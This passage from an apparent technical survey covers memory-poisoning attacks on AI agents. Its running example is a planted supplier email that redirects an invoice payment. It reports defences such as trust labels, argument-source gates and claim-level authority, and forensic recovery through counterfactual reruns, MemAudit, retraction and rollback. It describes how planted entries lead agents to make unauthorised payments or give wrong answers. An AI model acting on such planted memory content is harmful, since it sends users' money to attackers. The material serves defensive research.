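- **Labels enforced.** The runtime also keeps trusted and untrusted entries apart when it merges memories, and it prefers a value the user stated to any other. An untrusted memory can't start an action by itself. If the user requests an action and the agent wants to use an untrusted value for it, the runtime shows the user the value and its source and asks for confirmation. An approved value then counts as the user's own statement.

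A program plays the user. It always approves a correct value, and it approves a planted one 10% of the time.

| Model | Planted items saved | Attack success, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
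| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without a defence, most of the difference between models came from what they saved. Llama saved something from all 108 distinct planted documents. The other five models saved something from only 34 of 290 bluntly worded ones, but they saved plain statements more often. Sonnet saved 33 of 50 and Luna 37 of 50. This fits the earlier finding that screening catches orders much better than false facts.

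Caution about saving also keeps out genuine information. Luna saved none of the eight genuine payment accounts that arrived in outside documents, and Haiku saved three. Even with no defence, these two models failed to find the detail they needed in about one request in 20.

Visible labels were nearly enough to keep four models from using untrusted entries. When a request called for an action and only untrusted entries were available, Llama used them 99% of the time, Terra 68% and Luna 10%, while Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never did so in 566 cases. But when the models could see both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, all six chose the trusted one every time. Visible labels are therefore weakest when memory holds no trusted alternative, for example when the agent never stored the supplier's old account.

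For Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku, enforcement lowered the attack success rate by at most about one point. Motwani still recommends it, because a company can't know in advance whether its model will respect labels, and an update could change whether it does. The results for Llama and Terra support this.

The planted texts were fixed templates, and nobody adapted them to the defences. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often against the undefended agents and the visible labels. The enforced rules don't depend on wording, so rewording the text wouldn't get around them, but reworded text might persuade a person to approve a payment.

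### How much a confirmation is worth

With enforcement, the only attacks that succeeded were ones the simulated user approved. Motwani varied how careless that user was.

| Chance of approving a planted value | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6 Luna | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 10.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 15.3% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 0% |

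Even with a user who approved half of the planted values, only 15% of the attacks on Llama got through, probably because most never reached the user. The runtime rejected the planted instructions and kept the user's own value when a planted one contradicted it. The user therefore had to judge mainly the third of the planted items that supplied a missing value.

Real users may be more careless than this. In ordinary use, nearly every value they are asked to confirm is genuine, so they get used to approving. Motwani cites field studies in which the share of people who clicked through browser security warnings varied widely and was sometimes high.

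The zeros for Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku also depend on a simulated user who always gave the right answer. These models never proposed an untrusted value for an action, so there was nothing to approve. They asked the user for the detail instead. A real person asked for the supplier's account number might copy it from the attacker's email, and the runtime would then store it as the user's own statement. A confirmation that shows the source at least warns the user that the number came from an email.

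### What enforcement costs when nobody attacks

Motwani also ran the tasks without the planted items. The first three columns of figures show how many requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user. The last three show what happened to the rest under enforcement.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | User confirmed | Model asked the user | Detail lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
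| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% | 0% | 13% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 9% | 5% |

All six models reached exactly 86% because of how Motwani designed the test. Each of the 15 genuine outside details required one exchange with the user, the first time an action depended on it. Those exchanges accounted for 15 of the 105 requests, or 14%, leaving 86%.

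The 86% is therefore not an estimate for real companies, but the pattern behind it is useful. The number of confirmations depends on how many outside facts the agent relies on, not on how often it uses them. A company that pays the same supplier every month would confirm the account once. If the supplier changed banks, the company would have to confirm the new account too. The test doesn't cover this case because its facts never change.

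The test may also overestimate the drawbacks of trust labels, because once the agent reads an outside document, Motwani's runtime marks everything the agent writes for the rest of that session as untrusted.

Some genuine details were lost because untrusted entries expired before the agent needed them. Expiry limits how long a planted entry stays in memory, but it applies equally to planted and real account numbers. Confirmation helps because approved values no longer expire.

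### Merging trusted and untrusted entries

Surprisingly, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed fewer requests on their own when labels were shown than when labels were enforced. The cause was consolidation, because the runtime could merge the user's answer with an untrusted entry on the same topic when labels were shown. The merged entry took the lower trust label and the earlier expiry date, so a careful model asked the user again. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user in this condition, 80 were about a detail the user had already supplied.

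Merging trusted and untrusted entries also did harm under attack. With visible labels, the needed detail was missing for 12% of Sonnet's requests, compared with 2% under enforcement. Keeping the entries apart removed the effect.

Zhan and colleagues tested a more extreme version, in which every memory gets the least permissive label of any source in the history it was written from. Forbidden actions fell to 5.1%, but legitimate ones also fell, as most models stopped acting on memory.

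A related problem occurs even without an attacker. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, studied agents that keep track of who may approve purchases, system changes and trades. The agents sometimes misread a passing remark as a new permission, or failed to record that somebody had withdrawn one.

One remedy was a filter that kept a permission only if every source it cited was entitled to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%, and to 28% in finance. The filter deleted valid permissions whenever the record also cited a colleague. It also missed some false permissions, because a record can cite the right person and still misstate the permission's limits.

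Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three blocks of new messages worked better. On average over the three fields, it cut unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3% without reducing legitimate ones, but the model that writes the memory had to read up to three times as much text. In a small purchasing test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Rebuilding also requires the company to keep the full history. It corrects mistakes in note-taking but wouldn't help if the history contained a planted email.

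### What a gate can do besides refusing

A gate that finds an untrusted account number in a payment doesn't have to refuse the payment. In MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou give each tool a rule that names the sources allowed to supply each important argument. For example, a trusted bill or a new request from the user may supply the recipient of a payment, but an outside note may not. The gate checks where each argument came from and returns one of five verdicts:

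- **Allow:** the call goes ahead.
- **Deny:** the gate refuses the call and tells the agent that untrusted content is involved.
- **Require user:** the agent waits for the user to decide.
- **Strip and retry:** the runtime removes the untrusted entries from the context and asks the agent to try again.
- **Repair and retry:** the gate replaces the untrusted argument with one from a trusted source, records both, and retries the call.

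The company chooses how the gate handles untrusted arguments. Ouyang and Hou compared three of the options in their AgentDojo tests. The gate stopped all six banking attacks in those tests, both on the ordinary agent and on the one set up to trust its tools' records. The table shows how many of the user's six tasks the agent still completed.

| Configuration | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, trusting agent | Calls blocked, trusting agent |
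|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Deny | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 |
| Strip and retry | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 |
| Repair and retry | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |

Strip and retry was safe but inefficient, because the agent often attempted the same forbidden call again. Repair needed far fewer attempts. With only six tasks, though, the difference between four and five means little. The trusted replacement values also came from the benchmark's record of the correct bill, so the gate always had the right answer. A real company would need a reliable source, such as invoices fetched directly from a bank.

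Repair can also go wrong. If the supplier really has changed banks but the company's trusted register still lists the old account, the gate would replace the correct number with the outdated one and send the payment there. Asking the user is slower but safer when a genuine change and an attack look the same.

### Tokens and withheld memories

Checking a label takes well under a millisecond, so the main drawbacks are interruptions and lost information. Defences that call a language model also use extra tokens. *The Price of Safety* reports the token overhead of four defences on ordinary conversations without attacks. Keyword rules and a provenance check added no tokens. Using a model to look for suspicious messages added 1.5%, and using a model to decide whether to trust each retrieved memory added 3.0%. All four together added 4.5%.

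None of the defences reduced accuracy by a detectable amount, though the test could have missed a loss of a few points. The result also doesn't show that provenance checks have no effect on accuracy, because the conversations had no record of where each message came from. The check therefore treated every message as the user's and never blocked anything.

Accuracy may also not show how much a defence withholds. The model that judged retrieved memories dropped at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 dropped memories found good reason to drop only two. Of the others, 26 were relevant to the question, but dropping them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases. The judging model was given a short memory without its source or the question, so it had little information to judge by.

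Filters that read the text can also make legitimate tasks fail. Xu and colleagues tested a content filter on a memory store that contained irrelevant and misleading memories. The filter let through about half of the attacks and still reduced the success rate of legitimate tasks to 77%.

When several people share one memory, a strict rule can remove most of the useful memories. Li and colleagues tested the MINJA attack on an agent that answers questions about patient records. TMA-NM and separate memories for each user both stopped every attack from running a query on the wrong patient, but each removed about 70% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved. SAFE-Mem also stopped every such query and removed 2% of those memories. Its agent still drafted code for the wrong patient in 72% of the attacked questions, but a check on the tool call prevented the code from running.

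### Wrong answers without an action

A gate on consequential actions doesn't stop an agent from giving a false answer. Karunanidhi's planted entries made an assistant give the wrong number of playlists, which involved no payment, deletion or message. Similarly, if somebody asked the company's agent for the supplier's account number and then made the payment by hand, the gate would not stop the agent from giving a false number.

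Motwani's test included requests of this kind, such as adding a payment to a draft sheet without paying anything. When labels were visible and only untrusted entries were available, Llama used untrusted entries in all 171 drafts, Terra in 107 of 114, Sonnet in 74 of 156 and Gemini in none. The enforced rules don't require confirmation for drafts, and Motwani doesn't count a planted value in a draft as a successful attack, so zero successful attacks under enforcement doesn't mean that the agent's drafts were correct.

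SAFE-Mem extends the label to answers by deciding separately for each use of a memory. It sorts claims into five kinds, according to how much of the agent's behaviour they can determine:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

A description only reports what a source said, while an attribute states a fact about somebody or something. Each claim c has a kind, κ(c), and an authority, α(c), which is the strongest kind its source may establish. The claim can be used up to the level

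λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c))

A memory entry from an outside document has only enough authority to describe what the document said. The agent can use an entry from an email if the user asks what the email said about the supplier's bank. But if the user asks which account the supplier has, the answer must state an attribute of the supplier, so the runtime withholds the entry. If the user explicitly asks the agent to remember the new account, that request can raise the entry's authority.

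On MPBench, attacks on SAFE-Mem succeeded 1.5% to 6.2% of the time, depending on the model. The agent could recall 83% to 86% of what users had asked it to remember, more than without a defence. Part of that gain probably comes from SAFE-Mem also storing the user's original sentences. But with the same memory and no restrictions on its use, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time, so the protection comes from the restrictions.

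SAFE-Mem uses a language model to determine what kind of claim each request needs. With GPT-5.6-terra, the model's output matched human labels 94% of the time on whether a description was enough. If the model wrongly classifies a description as enough, the false account number can reach the answer. When a user does want to know what the email said, the agent will correctly report the false number, and the user still has to decide whether to believe it.

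## How can a poisoned entry be found and removed afterwards?

Suppose no gate stopped the payment. The supplier writes to ask why its invoice is unpaid, and the bank statement shows that the agent sent the money to an account the supplier doesn't recognise. The investigator now knows that the account number in memory was wrong, which is information that wasn't available to any filter or gate beforehand.

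The investigator still has to find the entry by reconstructing what the agent had in its context and testing which entry led to the payment. The investigator then has to trace that entry to its source and remove it, along with everything it influenced.

### Reconstructing what the agent saw

If the runtime logs the content of the entries it retrieves, the investigator can read them. Otherwise the investigator can repeat the memory search, but only on a copy of the store from the day of the payment, because consolidation may have rewritten the entries since then.

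Older copies of the memory store also help show when poison was added. Yang and colleagues compare snapshots from before and after a session to see which entries the session added or changed. A language model then judges whether those entries contain the planted text word for word, paraphrased, or only in part.

A log of write calls can't replace these copies, because it doesn't show what the memory system kept. *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed planted content from the first write to the final repair in 310 cases, using 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, the memory system accepted a write in 91.1% of cases, but the planted content was in the store afterwards in only 84.2%. The meaning of content can also change when the agent saves it. In one of the paper's examples, a supplier's document gives payment instructions valid until the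 end of June. The agent saves the instructions without the date, and in July it pays an invoice to an obsolete account.

### Rerunning the task without one entry

Suppose the runtime retrieved 15 entries before the payment. To find out which of them mattered, the investigator can rerun the task without one entry and see whether the outcome changes. This is called counterfactual testing. Ahad and colleagues, who found that one log-reading method wrongly blamed the model in all 64 of their cases, propose this procedure instead:

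1. Run the task three times with the full memory. If the harm doesn't recur in at least two runs, stop.
2. Rank the entries by how often agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the top entry and run the task three more times. If the harm no longer occurs in most of the runs, that entry is the cause.
4. Otherwise, put the entry back and try the next one.

For the supplier's invoice, the reruns would need a simulated payment tool and an invoice that is still unpaid. With 15 entries, the procedure takes at most 48 runs.

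It identified the planted document in 21 of 24 attacks (87.5%) and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. RAGForensics, which judges the content of documents, identified none of the planted documents. In the three failures, one model kept including patient identifiers after the document was removed. It also did so when Ahad and colleagues removed only the document's instructions. A 25th attack couldn't be tested because the harm didn't recur.

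These results are good but less certain than they look. Ahad and colleagues ran the experiment six times, changing the procedure and one of the documents between runs, and they report the sixth run because it was the first to meet all their criteria. Two earlier runs each had a false alarm. The sixth had none, but with only 14 harmless scenarios, the actual false alarm rate could still be around 20%. The comparison with RAGForensics is also lopsided, because the team chose the documents for their ability to pass content filters.

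Like any test that removes one input at a time, the procedure misses duplicates. If the agent had saved a second note about the new account, removing either one alone wouldn't change the payment. The investigator could remove entries in pairs, but 15 entries form 105 pairs, and testing them would take up to 315 more runs.

Counterfactual testing can identify which entry caused an action, but not whether that entry is false. If the supplier really had changed banks, removing the entry would change the payment just as much.

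### Can the investigator trust the rerun?

A rerun is informative only if it reproduces the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested whether restored copies do this, using 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with each other in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

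The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, so every copy started from the same wrong position and comparing the copies couldn't reveal the problem. Restoring the position removed all the differences. The final score was the same in every state, and it is unknown how much such differences would affect a model-driven agent. Still, an investigator should first rerun the task unchanged and compare the new log with the original.

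Removing an entry can also change more than intended, because the search may return the next-ranked entry in its place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list other changes an investigator can make, including inserting harmless text of the same length, or keeping the text and changing only its stated source. If marking the note as coming from an outside email makes the agent ask the user about the account, the missing label contributed to the fraud.

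### Entries that turn up in too many searches

Counterfactual testing starts after the harm. Ahad and colleagues also propose monitoring the store for entries that unusually different searches retrieve. Their three agents send different kinds of query to a shared store, and a planted policy document affects all three only if it turns up for each of them. They score a document m by

WRC(m) = average over all pairs of queries of d(q_i, q_j) · b(m, q_i, q_j)

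Here d is the distance in meaning between two queries, from 0 to 2, and b is 1 if both queries retrieve the document and 0 otherwise. The 18 planted documents scored about 1.49 or 1.54, and the eight ordinary ones all scored 0.

It is also a very small test. Each of the eight ordinary documents turned up for at most one kind of query, but a genuine company-wide rule about customer numbers in reports ought to turn up for all three. Such a rule would score just as high as a planted one. (There is also an error somewhere in the scores. With three queries, the average distance can't exceed 1.5, because three directions can't all point further apart than that. The program may have computed a sum instead of an average.)

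Ahad and colleagues argue that an attacker can't avoid detection without weakening the attack. They made 25 narrower versions of planted documents. Of these, 11 fell below the detection threshold, and all 11 stopped working. But their list of documents includes some that only two of the three queries retrieved and that still put a prohibited identifier in one of the three outputs. Those would score far below the threshold of 1.4848. They also acknowledge that several narrow documents, each aimed at one agent, could evade the monitor.

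The supplier's account number would score 0, because it only needs to be retrieved when somebody pays that supplier. Wide retrieval is a reason to check where a document came from, but not enough to justify deleting it.

### MemAudit

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine counterfactual testing with a search for entries that don't fit the rest of the store. For each harmful event, the system removes one retrieved memory at a time, reruns the agent and measures how much the harm falls. It also links memories with similar meanings and uses a small language model to detect contradictions between them. Each memory m then gets a score:

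suspicion(m) = 0.6 · influence(m) + 0.4 · anomaly(m)

A memory's influence is the total drop in harm when it is left out, and its anomaly score is high if it contradicts many similar memories. The system first puts both measures on a common scale. It scores every memory against the same unchanged store and removes the most suspicious ones only at the end, so an early deletion can't distort later tests.

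Tan and colleagues tested it on two versions of MINJA, the attack in which an ordinary user plants records through queries. In one, the agent gives a wrong answer to questions containing a certain word. In the other, a shopping agent buys the attacker's product. The table shows attack success rates before and after removal.

| Task and model | Before | Influence only | Anomaly only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
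| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 32% | 46% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 34% | 32% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 28% | 49% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83% | 48% | 47% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 46% | 45% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 46% | 50% | 0% |

The combination is clearly better than either part, and deleting the same number of memories at random barely helped. (Another table in the paper gives 0% instead of 10% for DeepSeek on questions, with the same share of poisoned memories.)

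However, the results depend heavily on setting the weight to 0.6. With 0.4 or 0.8, between 19% and 40% of attacks still succeeded. Tan and colleagues compared the weights on the same tasks they report results for, and a company investigating a new attack wouldn't know which weight to choose.

The method also needs somebody to notice the failure and define the harm. The paper says that the auditor doesn't know the attacker's goal, but its harm measure checks for the specific wrong answers or product that the attacker wanted. Defining the harm this way is realistic for the supplier's invoice, since the company knows which account received the money, but less realistic for a false fact that nobody has noticed.

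The method stops working when much of the store is poisoned. On question-answering tasks, it stopped the attack completely when 20% of memories were poisoned, but at 25% the attack still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time, almost as often as before the method was applied. For the shopping agent, it worked at 15% and failed at 24%. Tan and colleagues explain that poisoned memories start to support one another, so removing one changes little and none of them looks unusual. They suggest rolling back the store in such cases.

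The share of entries that are poisoned may not be the right measure of this risk. Karunanidhi's planted entries were a tiny part of the corpus, but three of them supported each wrong answer, so removing one would probably have changed little.

### Delete, retract or roll back

Once the investigator has found the entry, there are three ways to get rid of the false account number.

| Method | What it requires | What it may leave behind | What else it removes |
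|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the entry | The entry itself | Copies, summaries and merged entries | Other facts in the same entry |
| Retract the email and everything derived from it | A complete lineage record | Entries whose link to the email is missing | Harmless facts linked to the email |
| Roll back to a snapshot | A snapshot from before the email arrived | Nothing in the store | Everything the agent has learned since |

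Deleting the entry is the easiest fix, but memory systems often don't delete everything. Ding and colleagues found that systems usually give old records less weight rather than deleting them, so the right query can still retrieve them. Even when a user deletes a record, summaries made from it may survive. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists search indexes and copies as other places where deleted content can remain.

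Asking the agent to forget something may not delete it either. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested requests made in ordinary conversation. In A-MEM, a memory system that keeps linked notes, such a request can overwrite a note but can't delete one. Requests to replace a fact almost always worked, but most of the information that users asked it to delete survived. With a system like this, the company should give the agent the supplier's correct account number instead of telling it to forget the wrong one.

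Rolling back is more thorough. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that keeps versions of the whole memory and restores one when the user names it or describes the earlier state they want. In the supplier example, the email arrived on day 1 and the payment followed on day 30, so restoring a version from before the email would lose a month of legitimate memories. A version from day 5 would not help because it already contains the note. Even after the rollback, the email would still be in the mailbox, where the agent could read it again and save the same number.

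### Retracting a source

Retraction removes only what came from the email, so the agent keeps the rest of the month's memories. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that recovery should cover everything known to derive from a bad record, including summaries, rules, cached plans and skills.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that keeps bad entries out of use while the repair is under way. The system follows the lineage links from the retracted source and immediately withdraws every item it reaches. It then tries to rebuild each item from sources that are still valid, and puts the new version into use only if it passes a check. In the supplier example, the system would withdraw the merged entry and write a new one from the older entry about payment terms. The new entry would keep the thirty-day term and leave out the account number.

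Rebuilding everything can be expensive, so the system chooses what to rebuild by maximising

Σ (w_i − λ · c_i) · x_i

where x_i is 1 if it rebuilds item i and 0 if not, w_i is the item's value, c_i is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ sets how much cost matters. An item can be chosen only if every withdrawn item it depends on is chosen too. This recovered over 91% of what a full rebuild would have recovered, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

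Zhao and colleagues compared this with six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM. After a source was deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a software change, those systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items in use. MemoRepair left none, but that follows from its design, because the test gave it a complete lineage record. Most withdrawn items also never came back. After deletions, it restored 22.4% of the items it could try to rebuild in one benchmark and 5.1% in the other. After corrections, where the system received a replacement for the bad source, it restored 45.1% and 33.1%. (None of these events was an attack.)

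*Agentic Unlearning* (2026) counts each item's sources so that deleting one source doesn't remove items that have other support. The merged supplier entry would still have one valid source, the older entry, but that doesn't make it safe to keep, because its text still includes the false account number.

### When the agent's note has lost its source

Retraction works only if entries keep links to their sources. Suppose the agent's first note says that the supplier's invoices are payable to the new account, but doesn't record that this came from the email. When the company retracts the email, the runtime finds no entries derived from it, so the note, the merged entry and the false number all stay. If the note kept its link to the email but the merge dropped it, retraction deletes the note and leaves the merged entry, which is the one the agent uses.

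Motwani tested removal at the end of the 60 simulated sessions by retracting every document that had carried a planted item. When the agent's notes had no source, 67% to 93% of the planted items it had saved remained, depending on the model, and the rest had already been overwritten. When the runtime had kept labels recording the sources, none remained.

Motwani didn't measure how many harmless memories the retraction removed. It could have removed many, because the runtime linked each note to every outside document the agent had read earlier in that session. If the agent noted a customer's new address after reading the supplier's email, retracting the email would delete the address too.

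*memorywire* (2026) tested recovery on a store with 30 poisoned entries and scored each method by

RC = H(E, U) × R

where E is the share of poison removed, U is the share of useful memory kept, R measures whether the poison stays away, and H is the harmonic mean, which is zero if either value is zero. Doing nothing and wiping the store therefore both score zero. Methods based on provenance and rollback did best, while the content detectors in OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored only 0.036.

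When an instruction was embedded in an otherwise legitimate, trusted memory, no automatic method could remove it while preserving the rest of the store, because deleting the memory would also have deleted the true fact in it. The tool sends such entries to a person for review. The merged supplier entry is a similar mixture, and if its lineage is missing, someone has to separate the payment terms from the account number by hand.

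### How much good memory does a repair destroy?

Chen and colleagues measured this directly by making two copies of the state after the planted content was in the store. In one, the agent did a later task that might use the content. In the other, the user asked the agent to check its memory against authoritative files and correct or delete only what was unsafe, without saying which entry was bad. The table shows averages over the 24 combinations.

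| Checkpoint | Share |
|---|---|
| The memory system accepts a write | 91.1% of all cases |
| The planted content is in the store | 84.2% |
| The agent later retrieves it | 76.1% |
| The agent follows it | 53.7% |
| The harm occurs outside the agent, completing the attack | 50.3% |
| Repair removes or neutralises the planted content | 86.3% of poisoned cases |
| Repair keeps all the required harmless memories | 62.5% |
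| Repair does both | 56.1% |

The agents usually removed the poison, but in about 35% of those successful removals they also lost at least one harmless memory. The standard is strict because losing one such memory counts as a failure, so clearing the whole store always fails. The attack rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, since in the paper's detailed example the user asks the agent to save the planted rule.

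Results varied widely between combinations. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, the repair met both conditions in 93% of poisoned cases on OpenClaw but only 24% on Hermes. The model and the memory system were the same, so the difference came from the agent software and how it connects to the memory. The gap is too large to be explained by running each case only once per combination, or by errors from the model that judged the results, which agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

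A company can check its own repairs the same way, by copying the memory store beforehand and comparing the copy with the repaired version. After removing the false account number, it should confirm that the supplier's thirty-day payment term is still there.
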